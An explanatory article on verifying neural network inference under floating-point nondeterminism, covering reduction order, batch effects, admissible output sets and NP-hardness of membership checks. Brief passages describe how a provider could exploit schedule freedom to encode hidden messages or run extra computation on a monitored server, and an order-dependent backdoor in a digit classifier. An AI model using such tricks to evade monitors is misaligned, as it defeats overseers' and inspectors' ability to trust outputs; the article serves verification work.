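# Verifying neural network outputs when the computation is not deterministic

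## What is being checked and why honest runs differ

Inference means running a trained neural network on new input, such as a prompt, to produce text, an image or a score. Large networks need racks of specialised processors, so most users pay a company to run them and see only the output. Inference verification means checking whether that output came from the network and input the company claims to have used.

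*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up with two parties. The provider, who may not be honest, runs the model and returns the output. The verifier checks whether the output came from the stated model and input. Both work from a specification, which is everything they have agreed about the computation: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words, and the hardware and software the provider may use.

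The obvious check is for the verifier to rerun a trusted copy of the model on the same input, under the same specification, and compare the two outputs. In practice, honest runs often differ, which causes most of the difficulty in verification. If they always agreed to the last bit, the comparison would show whether the provider had been honest.

### Why the check matters

Kimi K2 is a language model whose maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone download the weights and sell access to it. Karvonen and colleagues cite evaluations in which some of these third-party services reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version. Similarity here is a coarse measure of whether the model called a tool (asked for an outside program to run, such as a search) in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures this by sending 4,000 requests to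 each service. Even repeat runs on the official service differ, because the test draws words at random. In November 2025 they averaged 76% on one version of the model and 84% on another, so a score of 72% is a smaller shortfall than it sounds. The lowest service that month scored 50.6% on the version where the official service averaged 84%, a gap that is much harder to explain by chance.

Odd benchmark scores don't always come from cheating. Moonshot AI attributes a significant portion of them to wrong settings for choosing words in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a faulty deployment on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, where only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls came through. The software had omitted the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and had made other errors in formatting prompts and reading tool calls.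 After repairs, the deployment scored 83.6%, about the same as the official service scores when compared with itself.

Faults of this sort can also last for weeks inside a company that serves its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, and it lasted until Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September. The company's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and complaints differed so much between platforms that no single cause was apparent.

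Another of the bugs sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Karvonen and colleagues blame it for the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in English answers, but Anthropic traces those to a separate misconfiguration. The missing-word bug began with a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which led to different words being ranked first. A rewrite meant to fix this exposed a deeper bug that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A verifier that accepted every discrepancy with a numerical explanation could easily have accepted these errors.

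### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a fractional number with a fixed count of significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. Neural networks can run with very few. BF16, a common format for language models, keeps 8 significant bits, compared with 11 for FP16 and 24 for FP32, the standard 32-bit format. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078.

Floating-point addition, the computer's version of addition, is not associative, which means that the grouping of the numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 0.0027, b = 0.0016 and c = 1, in a format where the next number that can be represented after 1 is 1.0078. Adding a and b first gives 0.0043. Adding c then gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to 1.0078 and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding b and c first gives 1.0016, which rounds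 down to 1. Adding a then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The number of possible totals grows quickly as lists get longer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, eight numbers whose true total is zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings. More precision shrinks the discrepancies but doesn't eliminate them. The two sums above agree in FP32, but when Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled a million 64-bit numbers in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, the total still changed by up to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Even discrepancies this small can matter, because some correctness tests in the chemistry program CP2K allow only 10⁻¹⁴.

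### What changes the order

Nearly all the computation in a neural network is multiplication and addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum that can have thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) may split that sum among its cores, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the partial sums. The order of these additions is called the reduction order. Kernels are the small programs that carry out such operations on a GPU. A software library holds many kernels for the same operation, each fast for some matrix shapes and slow for others.

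Batch size is the most common reason for the order of additions to change. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the library splits single sums among several cores. The user's numbers are the same in both cases, but the rounding differs. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the top row of a 2,048-row batch. The two results differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs were between −1,000 and 1,000, so a single product could reach a million.

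The choice of kernel can change the output even at a fixed batch size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) replaced one attention kernel with another that does the same mathematics. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from earlier words. The replacement changed the generated text on 39 to 55% of maths prompts across three model families. Rerunning the same kernel, which Verma tested on one of the models, changed the text on under 1% of prompts. Prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts share an opening, changed the text on 30 to 52% of prompts.

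In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) compared runs across machines and found that hardware and library versions also affect the results. The circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix add numbers in an order fixed in the hardware, and that order varies between GPU generations. The chips' approximations of exponentials and square roots also vary between generations. Two GPUs of the same model, rented from different companies, gave identical results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, shifted a neural network's internal values by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100 GPU.

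Expert routing is the least settled item on the list. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or a piece of one) through a few of its many sub-networks, the "experts". Karvonen and colleagues warn that limits on each expert's capacity can make one user's result depend on what other users in the batch have sent. A tiny rounding difference could also send a token to a different expert. In Cankaya's tests, however, several mixture-of-experts models gave bit-identical results on repeated runs, and the number of neighbouring requests affected results but their content never did. Verma compared batch sizes on two such models and found at least as many distinct texts as from ordinary models, but the models also differed in size and software, and Verma did not log which experts the tokens went to. Routing may well amplify small differences, but these tests do not show that it does.

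### Randomness and unrecorded conditions

One source of variation is random, so two identical runs can differ. An atomic addition lets many cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order depends on memory traffic, clock speed and heat. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that when a sum relied on atomic additions alone, the variation clearly departed from the normal distribution that engineers often assume.

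Atomic additions are rare in language-model inference. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels that unpack weights compressed to small integers. One compressed model's outputs varied from run to run with such a kernel but not with another kernel.

Everything else listed above is repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. Users still see variation because the batch size depends on server load, which changes for reasons no single user can observe. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) separated run-to-run variation from the effect of batching on a small model in FP16. Running each input alone twice changed the top-ranked token at none of 32,640 positions, while running the same inputs in a batch of 32 changed it at 62. In a sweep of batch sizes, sizes 16, 32 and 64 gave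 exactly the same error statistics, which suggests a few fixed arithmetic paths more than random noise.

When a run had no atomic additions, Cankaya could reproduce it bit for bit by fixing the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one integer per step. Without that log, an honest run could give any of a range of results, and the verifier can't tell which one to expect.

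### From logits to text

When a network's output is a number, a small rounding error usually causes a small error in the answer. But a language model generates text by choosing one token at a time, and a small rounding error can change which token it chooses.

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, picks the token with the highest logit. Otherwise the software samples a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Many serving engines sample with the Gumbel-Max trick, in which the software draws a random number z for every token and picks the token with the largest ℓ + T·z, where ℓ is the token's logit and T is the temperature.

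A random seed is the starting value from which the software generates those random numbers. Two runs with the same seed use the same z at each token, so they pick the same token if their logits also match. The seed does not keep the logits the same between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers users a seed setting and a "fingerprint" of its system, but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

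A rounding error changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. In all 62 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a longer text. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

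The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two runs continue from different texts and may never match again. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three of the contest's 30 problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero.

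In the best-known test of this kind, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct outputs. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later differences produced the other distinct outputs. When the lab used kernels that keep the same reduction order at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

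The most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times in the thousand runs. Two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time, so a verifier that required identical text would reject an honest provider more than 90% of the time. A majority vote among several reruns would not help, since no text came close to a majority.

### Replaying a finished text

Comparing two whole texts is too strict, and it is also wasteful because the text after the first difference gives the verifier almost no information. The verifier can do better without generating a second text.

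Generation is slow because the model cannot start on token 500 until it has token 499. The verifier already has all the tokens, so it can feed the prompt and the provider's complete answer into the model as one input and compute the logits at every position in a single pass. The mathematics is the same as in generation, but the GPU processes many tokens at once and spends less time idle. Karvonen and colleagues report 3 to 5 times the throughput of generation. The verifier still needs the full model and hardware that can run it.

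Replay also keeps the comparison aligned, because the verifier computes its logits at each position from the tokens the provider actually returned. One changed token therefore counts as one discrepancy and does not throw off the comparison at later positions. Even a verifier with the provider's exact hardware and software can expect small rounding differences, because processing a text in parallel uses matrices of different shapes, and so different reduction orders, from generating it token by token. On one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured batch-induced errors of the same size in both modes, which is some evidence that replay does not add a much larger error of its own.

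### Hard problems and easy certificates

If the provider logged nothing about how it added the numbers, the verifier might check whether any permitted order of addition could have produced the output. This requires a search, possibly through an enormous number of orders, and computer science has standard terms for how hard such searches are.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind. A classic example is whether some of the numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a given target. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists roughly equate this with "tractable". Trying every selection from the list takes more than polynomial time, since each extra number doubles the work, and 40 numbers already allow more than a trillion selections.

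NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of extra information that lets someone confirm the answer in polynomial time. For the list of numbers, the certificate is the selection, which anyone can check by adding up its numbers. Finding the selection may be far harder than checking it.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as the list problem, is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, which is the open question known as P versus NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many instances of an NP-hard problem are easy. The list problem, for example, is manageable whenever the numbers are small.

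A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate. "Does every selection miss the target?" is an example, because a single selection that hits the target proves that the answer is no. There is no known short proof of a "yes" that works in general. Similarly, an honest provider under suspicion can prove that its output is possible by handing over the order of additions it used, which the verifier can repeat. But a verifier that wants to prove an output impossible has to rule out every permitted order, and there may be no short way to do that.

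## Stating which outputs count as correct

The simplest specification allows one output for each input. *Sable* (2026), a scheme for proving cryptographically that a language model ran as promised, requires that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output and F is a fixed function of the weights W, the prompt x and a random seed r that the provider did not choose. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) also treats the specification as a function, which serves as both the reference implementation and the test of correctness.

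*Sable* acknowledges that floating-point inference is not a function in this sense, because the result depends on more than W, x and r. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning the computation, and warns that equality checks cannot settle them unless the computation is reproducible bit for bit. When it is not, a verifier has to decide what to check instead of equality.

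### From one answer to a set

One more input turns the computation back into a function. Let s be a schedule, meaning all the choices left open by the specification that affect rounding in one run, including the reduction order of every sum. Given the weights, the input, any seed and the schedule, only one output is possible. Call it F(x, s). The admissible set R(x) contains every output that at least one permitted schedule produces:

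R(x) = { F(x, s) : s is a permitted schedule }

An output y counts as correct if it belongs to R(x). When R(x) has one element, the verifier can run the model once and test for equality. When R(x) has several elements, the verifier has to decide whether y is one of them, which is called the membership problem. A mismatch with the verifier's own run then doesn't prove that y is incorrect, since the two runs may have followed different schedules.

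Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, similarly define a deployed neural network's value on an input as a set when the order of operations can vary. The set contains every output vector with a probability above zero. They deliberately ignore how probable each vector is, so even a result that appears once in a million runs belongs to the set. A verifier using this definition would therefore not reject an honest provider's output because of an unusual batch size.

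Thinking Machines Lab collected 80 different answers about Richard Feynman in a thousand runs. All 80 belong to the same admissible set if the specification permits every batch size that occurred. The set may also contain answers that never appeared, so rerunning the model can prove that an output is admissible, if the output turns up, but not that it is inadmissible.

### A sum with eight answers

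Even a single sum can have a strange set of admissible results. For example, a specification might allow 3, 5, 11, 2³⁰ and −2³⁰ to be added in FP32 in any order. The exact total is 19.

The FP32 numbers closest to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion) are 128 above it and 64 below it. If the computer adds 11 to 2³⁰, it rounds the result to the nearest FP32 number, which is 2³⁰ itself. Adding any of the small numbers, or the sum of all three, to 2³⁰ or −2³⁰ likewise leaves the large number unchanged.

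A small number is therefore lost unless the two huge ones cancel before it is added. Adding 2³⁰ and −2³⁰ first gives 0, and the rest then add up to 19. Starting with 2³⁰ and adding 11, then −2³⁰, then the rest gives 8, because the 11 is lost. Depending on the order, any selection of the small numbers can be lost, so the possible results are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 16 and 19.

No order gives 13, although 13 is closer to the exact total than five of the eight possible results are. To find out whether 13 is reachable, the verifier has to check whether some subset of 3, 5 and 11 adds up to 13. This is the list problem from the previous section, and it gives a first idea of why membership is NP-hard in general.

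The five numbers can be added in 105 orders. Of these, 48 give 0 and only 15 give the exact total. The results 3, 5 and 11 each come from 8 orders, and the results 8, 14 and 16 each come from 6.

*Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms* (Monroe and Job, 2020) explains how to count the orders in which a list of any length can be summed. Each order is a binary tree, with the numbers at the leaves and an addition at every fork. Swapping the two branches at a fork does not change the result, because the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic guarantees that a + b equals b + a.

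A tree that adds n − 1 numbers has n − 1 leaves and n − 2 additions, and an nth number can join at any of these 2n − 3 places. Two numbers have 1 order, so three have 1 × 3 = 3, four have 3 × 5 = 15 and five have 15 × 7 = 105. For n numbers the count is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3), written (2n − 3)!!. For ten numbers it is 34,459,425.

A schedule includes an order for every sum in the network, so the number of possible schedules is the product of the number of possible orders for each sum. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, with one order for each list length throughout the network. Real kernels can add two lists of the same length in different orders, so a full schedule has to record the order for each sum separately.

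### Loose and strict specifications

The admissible set depends on the specification, so the two parties can shrink the set by agreeing on a more detailed specification. Here are five possible rules for adding the same five numbers.

| Rule for adding 3, 5, 11, 2³⁰, −2³⁰ | Permitted orders | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 105 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 16, 19 |
| Add one number at a time to a running total, in any sequence | 60 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 16, 19 |
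| Keep splitting the list as evenly as possible, with the numbers in any sequence | 30 | 0, 8, 14, 16, 19 |
| Keep the listed sequence, with any grouping | 14 | 0, 3, 8, 19 |
| Keep the listed sequence and add from left to right | 1 | 0 |

Requiring a running total removes 45 orders, but every result is still possible. The number of different results matters to the verifier, and the number of orders can be a poor guide to it.

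Under the strictest rule, only 0 counts as correct, even though it is further from the exact total than any other result in the table. A provider that returned 19 would fail the check. Strict rules make honest runs agree with each other but do not always make them more accurate.

C++ programmers already choose between strict and loose rules for adding numbers. The standard function std::accumulate adds from left to right, so its result is fixed. The function std::reduce may regroup the additions to run them in parallel, so its result may vary. *Canonical Parallel Reduction*, a draft proposal for the language, would add a function that groups the additions in a fixed tree. This still suits parallel hardware, so a strict specification need not require adding numbers one by one.

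Inference on whole networks can also be made exactly reproducible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists six obstacles to replicating inference exactly and gives a method for removing each. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. With this change, a small language model gave identical logits on an Apple chip and an AMD server chip, which use different instruction sets.

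Once the specification fixes the hardware and software, Cankaya's batch-size log leaves only one correct result for floating-point arithmetic, so the check becomes pass or fail.

Even if the batch size is unknown, there may be fewer distinct results than schedules. In Cankaya's tests of token-by-token generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical output. When the model processed a whole text at once, batch size did not affect the output for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

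### What a loose specification lets through

A provider that can choose its schedule can use it to select among the admissible outputs. If there are eight, the choice can encode three bits of hidden information, and even a perfect membership check would accept all eight. Cankaya warns that an adversary could use this kind of freedom to send hidden messages or run extra computation on a monitored server. This matters a great deal when rival governments are checking each other's data centres, but it may not matter to a customer who only wants a decent answer.

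An admissible set can also contain results that are completely wrong. Szász and colleagues started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons whose sums depend on the order of addition, like the five-number sum above. An unexpected total activated a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changed the network's answers. On one GPU set-up, the altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

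If the specification permits both batch sizes, both the right label and the wrong one would be admissible for most images. Someone has to tamper with the weights to cause this, so it isn't a risk from ordinary rounding. But a membership check can only show that an output is consistent with the agreed weights, so if those weights are bad, bad outputs will pass.

### Reachable results

A verifier could count an output as correct if a permitted schedule can produce it, if it is close to the output of a reference run (the verifier's own trusted execution of the model), or if the model could plausibly have produced it.

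Completeness and soundness help in comparing these definitions. A check is complete if it accepts every output that an honest run could give, and sound if it rejects every other output. Szász and colleagues apply these terms instead to tools that prove properties of a network. Such a tool is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it proves every true property.

If "correct" means "reachable", an exact check for membership in the reachable set is sound and complete by definition. The check is hard to carry out because the search takes a lot of computation and the verifier may not know which schedules the provider's system can follow. Szász and colleagues consider the set of possible trees in a complex system very hard to model, and argue that tools for proving a network safe should account for all of them.

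If a verifier permitted every reduction tree, no honest provider would fail because of an unexpected reduction order. But the check would also accept results that could only come from an order no real GPU uses, so it would be less sound as a test of what the provider's system could produce.

Someone also has to decide which implementations to permit. Karvonen and colleagues compared several honest set-ups of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One that used Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as a set-up that stored some intermediate results in only 8 bits. They left the Hugging Face set-up out of their main baseline and concluded that the end user has to decide whether such differences are acceptable. The question has no purely mathematical answer, because the Hugging Face software and the reference software implement the same model.

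An output can also be reachable without having been honestly computed. A provider could run a cheaper model that happens to give the same output, and checking the output alone would not reveal this. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95% of tokens still matched the trusted set-up exactly after small departures from the specification. They regard an identical text as effectively legitimate, which seems right for a user who only wants the text, but it would not satisfy an inspector who needs to know what the hardware was doing.

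### Results close to a reference run

It is much easier to test whether an output is close to a reference. The verifier does a reference run and accepts any output that differs from the result by no more than a set amount, called the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) presents a protocol based on this idea for networks that run on mixed hardware.

In the five-number example, suppose the reference run gives 0. To accept all eight possible results, the verifier needs a tolerance of 19, but then it also accepts 13 and every other number between −19 and 19. If the reference run gives 8, a tolerance of 11 is enough, but 13 still passes. Any tolerance wide enough for all eight results accepts every number between 0 and 19, so the check is complete but not sound.

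A narrower tolerance can accept incorrect results and also reject correct ones. With a reference result of 0 and a tolerance of 5, the verifier accepts 4, which no order can give. It rejects 8, 11, 14, 16 and 19, which are the results of 41 of the 105 honest orders, including all 15 that give the exact total.

The example exaggerates the problem because it uses two huge numbers that cancel. In a real network, the results of honest runs usually lie much closer together, and a user may accept a number that no honest run could produce if it is very close to a number that one could produce. Requiring closeness is then reasonable, but it does not prove that an honest run could have produced the output.

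Two honestly generated texts can diverge after a single token, so closeness between texts has to be measured on the logits during replay, or on a score calculated from them.

### Plausible text

If the provider samples words at random and the specification does not include a seed, the verifier can't expect any particular text. A rule that accepts whatever the model could plausibly have written would exclude very little, because the model could have written almost anything.

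The software turns logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If token i has logit ℓᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of being chosen. A token whose logit is 20 below the leader's, at a temperature of 1, is about two billionths as likely as the leader. That is tiny, but it isn't zero. Since every token is possible at every step, so is every text.

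If each random draw counts as a choice left open, the set R(x) of correct outputs for input x contains essentially every text up to the length limit. Checking membership is then trivial, because any such text passes, including a reply copied from another model or a page of gibberish.

If a specification counts any possible output as correct, and every output is possible, then it rules out nothing, and a check that accepts everything is both sound and complete.

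Rounding can make extremely unlikely tokens impossible to sample, and many providers filter out all but the most likely tokens before sampling. A verifier can therefore reject a text containing a token that the filter would certainly have removed. This check is weak, because a filter that always keeps 50 tokens still allows 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens.

The verifier could also require that some 64-bit seed produce the text, without specifying which one. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such seeds, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ texts of four tokens, so this check would rule out most longer texts. But to reject a text, the verifier might have to try every seed, which is impractical.

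A verifier could instead reject texts that are possible but very unlikely. This statistical test gives up completeness, because honest sampling occasionally produces an unlikely text, which the test would reject. It can also accept texts from the wrong model. Karvonen and colleagues took a model with weights compressed to 4 bits and adjusted its temperature until its texts had the same average score under the original model as the original model's own texts. A test based on that average then did little better than chance at telling the two models apart.

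If the specification includes a known seed, only rounding can make the provider's and verifier's choices differ. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest outputs with the right seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where the provider and verifier differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

*Sable* specifies a seed that the server did not choose. If the provider could pick the seed, it could correctly compute a thousand answers with different seeds and return the one that best suited its interests, such as the one most flattering to its products. The verifier would have no grounds for rejecting that answer, because it would be admissible under the seed reported with it.

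## How hard it is to decide membership

Deciding whether an output y is in the admissible set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and one may not exist. A verifier could try every permitted schedule, but there are usually far too many.

### A schedule as a certificate

The membership problem is in NP because a schedule is a certificate. Given a schedule, the verifier runs the model once, adds the numbers in the stated order and compares the result with y.

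A short certificate can replace the search. Park and colleagues write an order for adding n numbers as a list of n − 1 pairs. Each pair gives the positions of the next two numbers to add, and their sum replaces them before the next step. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the pairs take up about 12 kilobytes, although the number of possible orders has more than 14,000 digits. Adding the numbers in the listed order takes about as long as an ordinary run, plus the time to check that the specification permits that order.

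Proving that membership is NP-hard takes more work. The usual method is to show how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as a membership question, so that a fast algorithm for membership would also solve the known problem. The constructions below do this for subset sum and 3-SAT. Neither comes from a published paper, but both are short enough to check by hand.

### Subset sum in one long addition

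The list problem, known as subset sum, is to decide whether some of the given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target t. The five-number example added 2³⁰ and −2³⁰ to a small list, which turned the problem into a question about rounding. The same method works for any list if the huge number is big enough and the format is precise enough.

Let A be the sum of the aᵢ, and choose a format with p significant bits, where 2ᵖ is greater than A. The format can then add the aᵢ to each other without rounding. Append M = 2²ᵖ⁺¹ and −M to the list. The closest number to M in this format is 2ᵖ⁺¹ away. Adding or subtracting anything up to A moves M by less than half that distance, so the result rounds back to M.

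Whatever the order of addition, M and −M are eventually added together at some node of the tree. Any aᵢ added to either of them before then is lost to rounding, so the two cancel to exactly 0. The remaining aᵢ are added exactly, so the final result is always the sum of a subset of the aᵢ.

Every selection is also reachable, by adding the unwanted numbers to M one at a time, then adding −M, then adding the wanted numbers. So the target t is a reachable result exactly when some selection adds up to t, and a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding membership would also solve subset sum in polynomial time.

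A weakness of this proof is that subset sum is only hard when the numbers are long. In the hard instances, the number of digits grows with the length of the list, so the precision p has to grow too, but GPUs don't offer formats of unlimited precision.

In FP32, p is 24 and A must stay below 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. The problem can then be solved with dynamic programming, a method that builds up a table of partial answers. The table starts with the total 0. For each number in the list, the algorithm adds the number to every total in the table and records the new totals alongside the old ones. With 3, 5 and 11, the table holds 0 and 3 after the first number; 0, 3, 5 and 8 after the second; and all eight reachable results after the third. 13 is not among them, so it is unreachable. The table never has more than about 16.8 million entries, so a list of 1,000 numbers takes at most 17 billion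 simple steps, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

Deciding membership for a single sum in a fixed format cannot be NP-hard unless P equals NP. FP32 has only about four billion different numbers, so a very long list must contain many repeats. The number of distinct sub-lists therefore grows only as a power of the list's length, and an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time. The exponent is in the billions, so this algorithm is impractical. Still, a hardness proof for number formats used in practice has to use many sums at once, and a neural network contains many sums.

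### A 3-SAT network in FP32

The building block is the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. After 2²⁴, the next number that FP32 can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. The exact value 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴, so adding from left to right gives 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1. The third order starts with 1 − 2²⁴, which FP32 can represent exactly, and also gives 1.

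Szász and colleagues used the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to detect precision, since adding from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The same sum can make a neuron's output depend on the order of addition. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies the function ReLU(z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and keeps the rest. If a neuron has three inputs equal to 1, weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and a constant of 0, its output in 32-bit arithmetic is 0 or 1, depending only on the order of addition. In a network with n such neurons, the schedule can set each of the n outputs to 0 or 1.

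These free bits can stand for the variables in a logic problem, 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and theorists often start from it to prove that other problems are hard.

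To turn a formula into a network, give each variable one of the switching neurons, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then add a neuron for each clause that computes

u = ReLU(1 − number of true literals in the clause).

A negated variable contributes 1 − x to this count, which the neuron can handle by adjusting its weight and its constant. If the clause is false, no literal is true and u is 1. If the clause is true, the number in brackets is 0 or negative, so u is 0. The last neuron computes

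output = ReLU(1 − sum of all the u values).

The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 if any clause is false.

As an example, take the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)". The two clause neurons compute u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). Here are the results for three of the eight settings.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
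| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order of addition matters only in the switching neurons. The clause neurons add a few small whole numbers, which FP32 does exactly. In a formula with many millions of clauses, rounding could affect the last sum, but it can't turn a positive count of false clauses into zero. So the construction works in FP32 for formulas of any length.

The network's weights and input are fixed, and only the schedule can vary. The output 1 is in the admissible set exactly when the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes it true. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only n + m + 1 neurons, so the network is quick to build. A polynomial-time algorithm for membership would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. This makes membership NP-hard in ordinary FP32, and since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete. In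 BF16, the numbers 256, 1 and −256 give the same switch, since their sum is 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition.

Allowing an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier, because the network here has only two possible outputs and they are far apart. Deciding whether it can produce anything above one half is as hard as deciding whether it can produce exactly 1. Finding the largest output that any schedule can produce is also NP-hard, for the same reason.

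A small change to the network answers the objection that real software doesn't choose a separate order for every neuron. In the definition that Park and colleagues use, all sums of the same length share one order. Every switching neuron now gets 3n inputs, all equal to 1, and puts the weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ on its own three inputs and 0 on the rest. One order for 3n numbers can treat each group of three differently, and adding zeros changes nothing, so the n bits are still independent even though all the neurons share an order.

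The most similar published network, in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), also encodes a 3-SAT formula using ReLU neurons. It takes the variables as input and counts the clauses they satisfy. Its inputs can be any real numbers, so it needs extra neurons to handle values between 0 and 1. The network above gets its variables from rounding, which can only produce 0 or 1.

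### Finding the most accurate order

Numerical analysts studying which order of addition is most accurate reached a related hardness result long before the problem of checking language models arose.

In 2000, Kao and Wang, in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, studied this question in a standard model of rounding. In the model, each addition can introduce an error of up to a fixed small fraction α of its result. If I₁, …, Iₙ₋₁ are the intermediate sums, including the final total, then the error in the total is at most about

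α × (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |Iₙ₋₁|).

This is the worst-case error for this order of addition, and it is small when the intermediate sums stay small. For the numbers 1,000, 1 and −1,000, adding from left to right gives intermediate sums of 1,001 and 1, so the bracket is 1,002. Adding 1,000 and −1,000 first gives intermediate sums of 0 and 1, so the bracket is 1.

Kao and Wang proved that finding the order of addition with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when the list contains both positive and negative numbers. Their proof starts from 3-PARTITION, which asks whether 3m numbers can be split into m groups of three with equal totals. They extend the list with positive and negative numbers chosen so that each group with the right total cancels to exactly zero. The smallest possible error then reaches a certain value only if the whole list splits into such groups. When all the numbers have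 the same sign, Huffman coding finds the best order in about n log n steps for n numbers.

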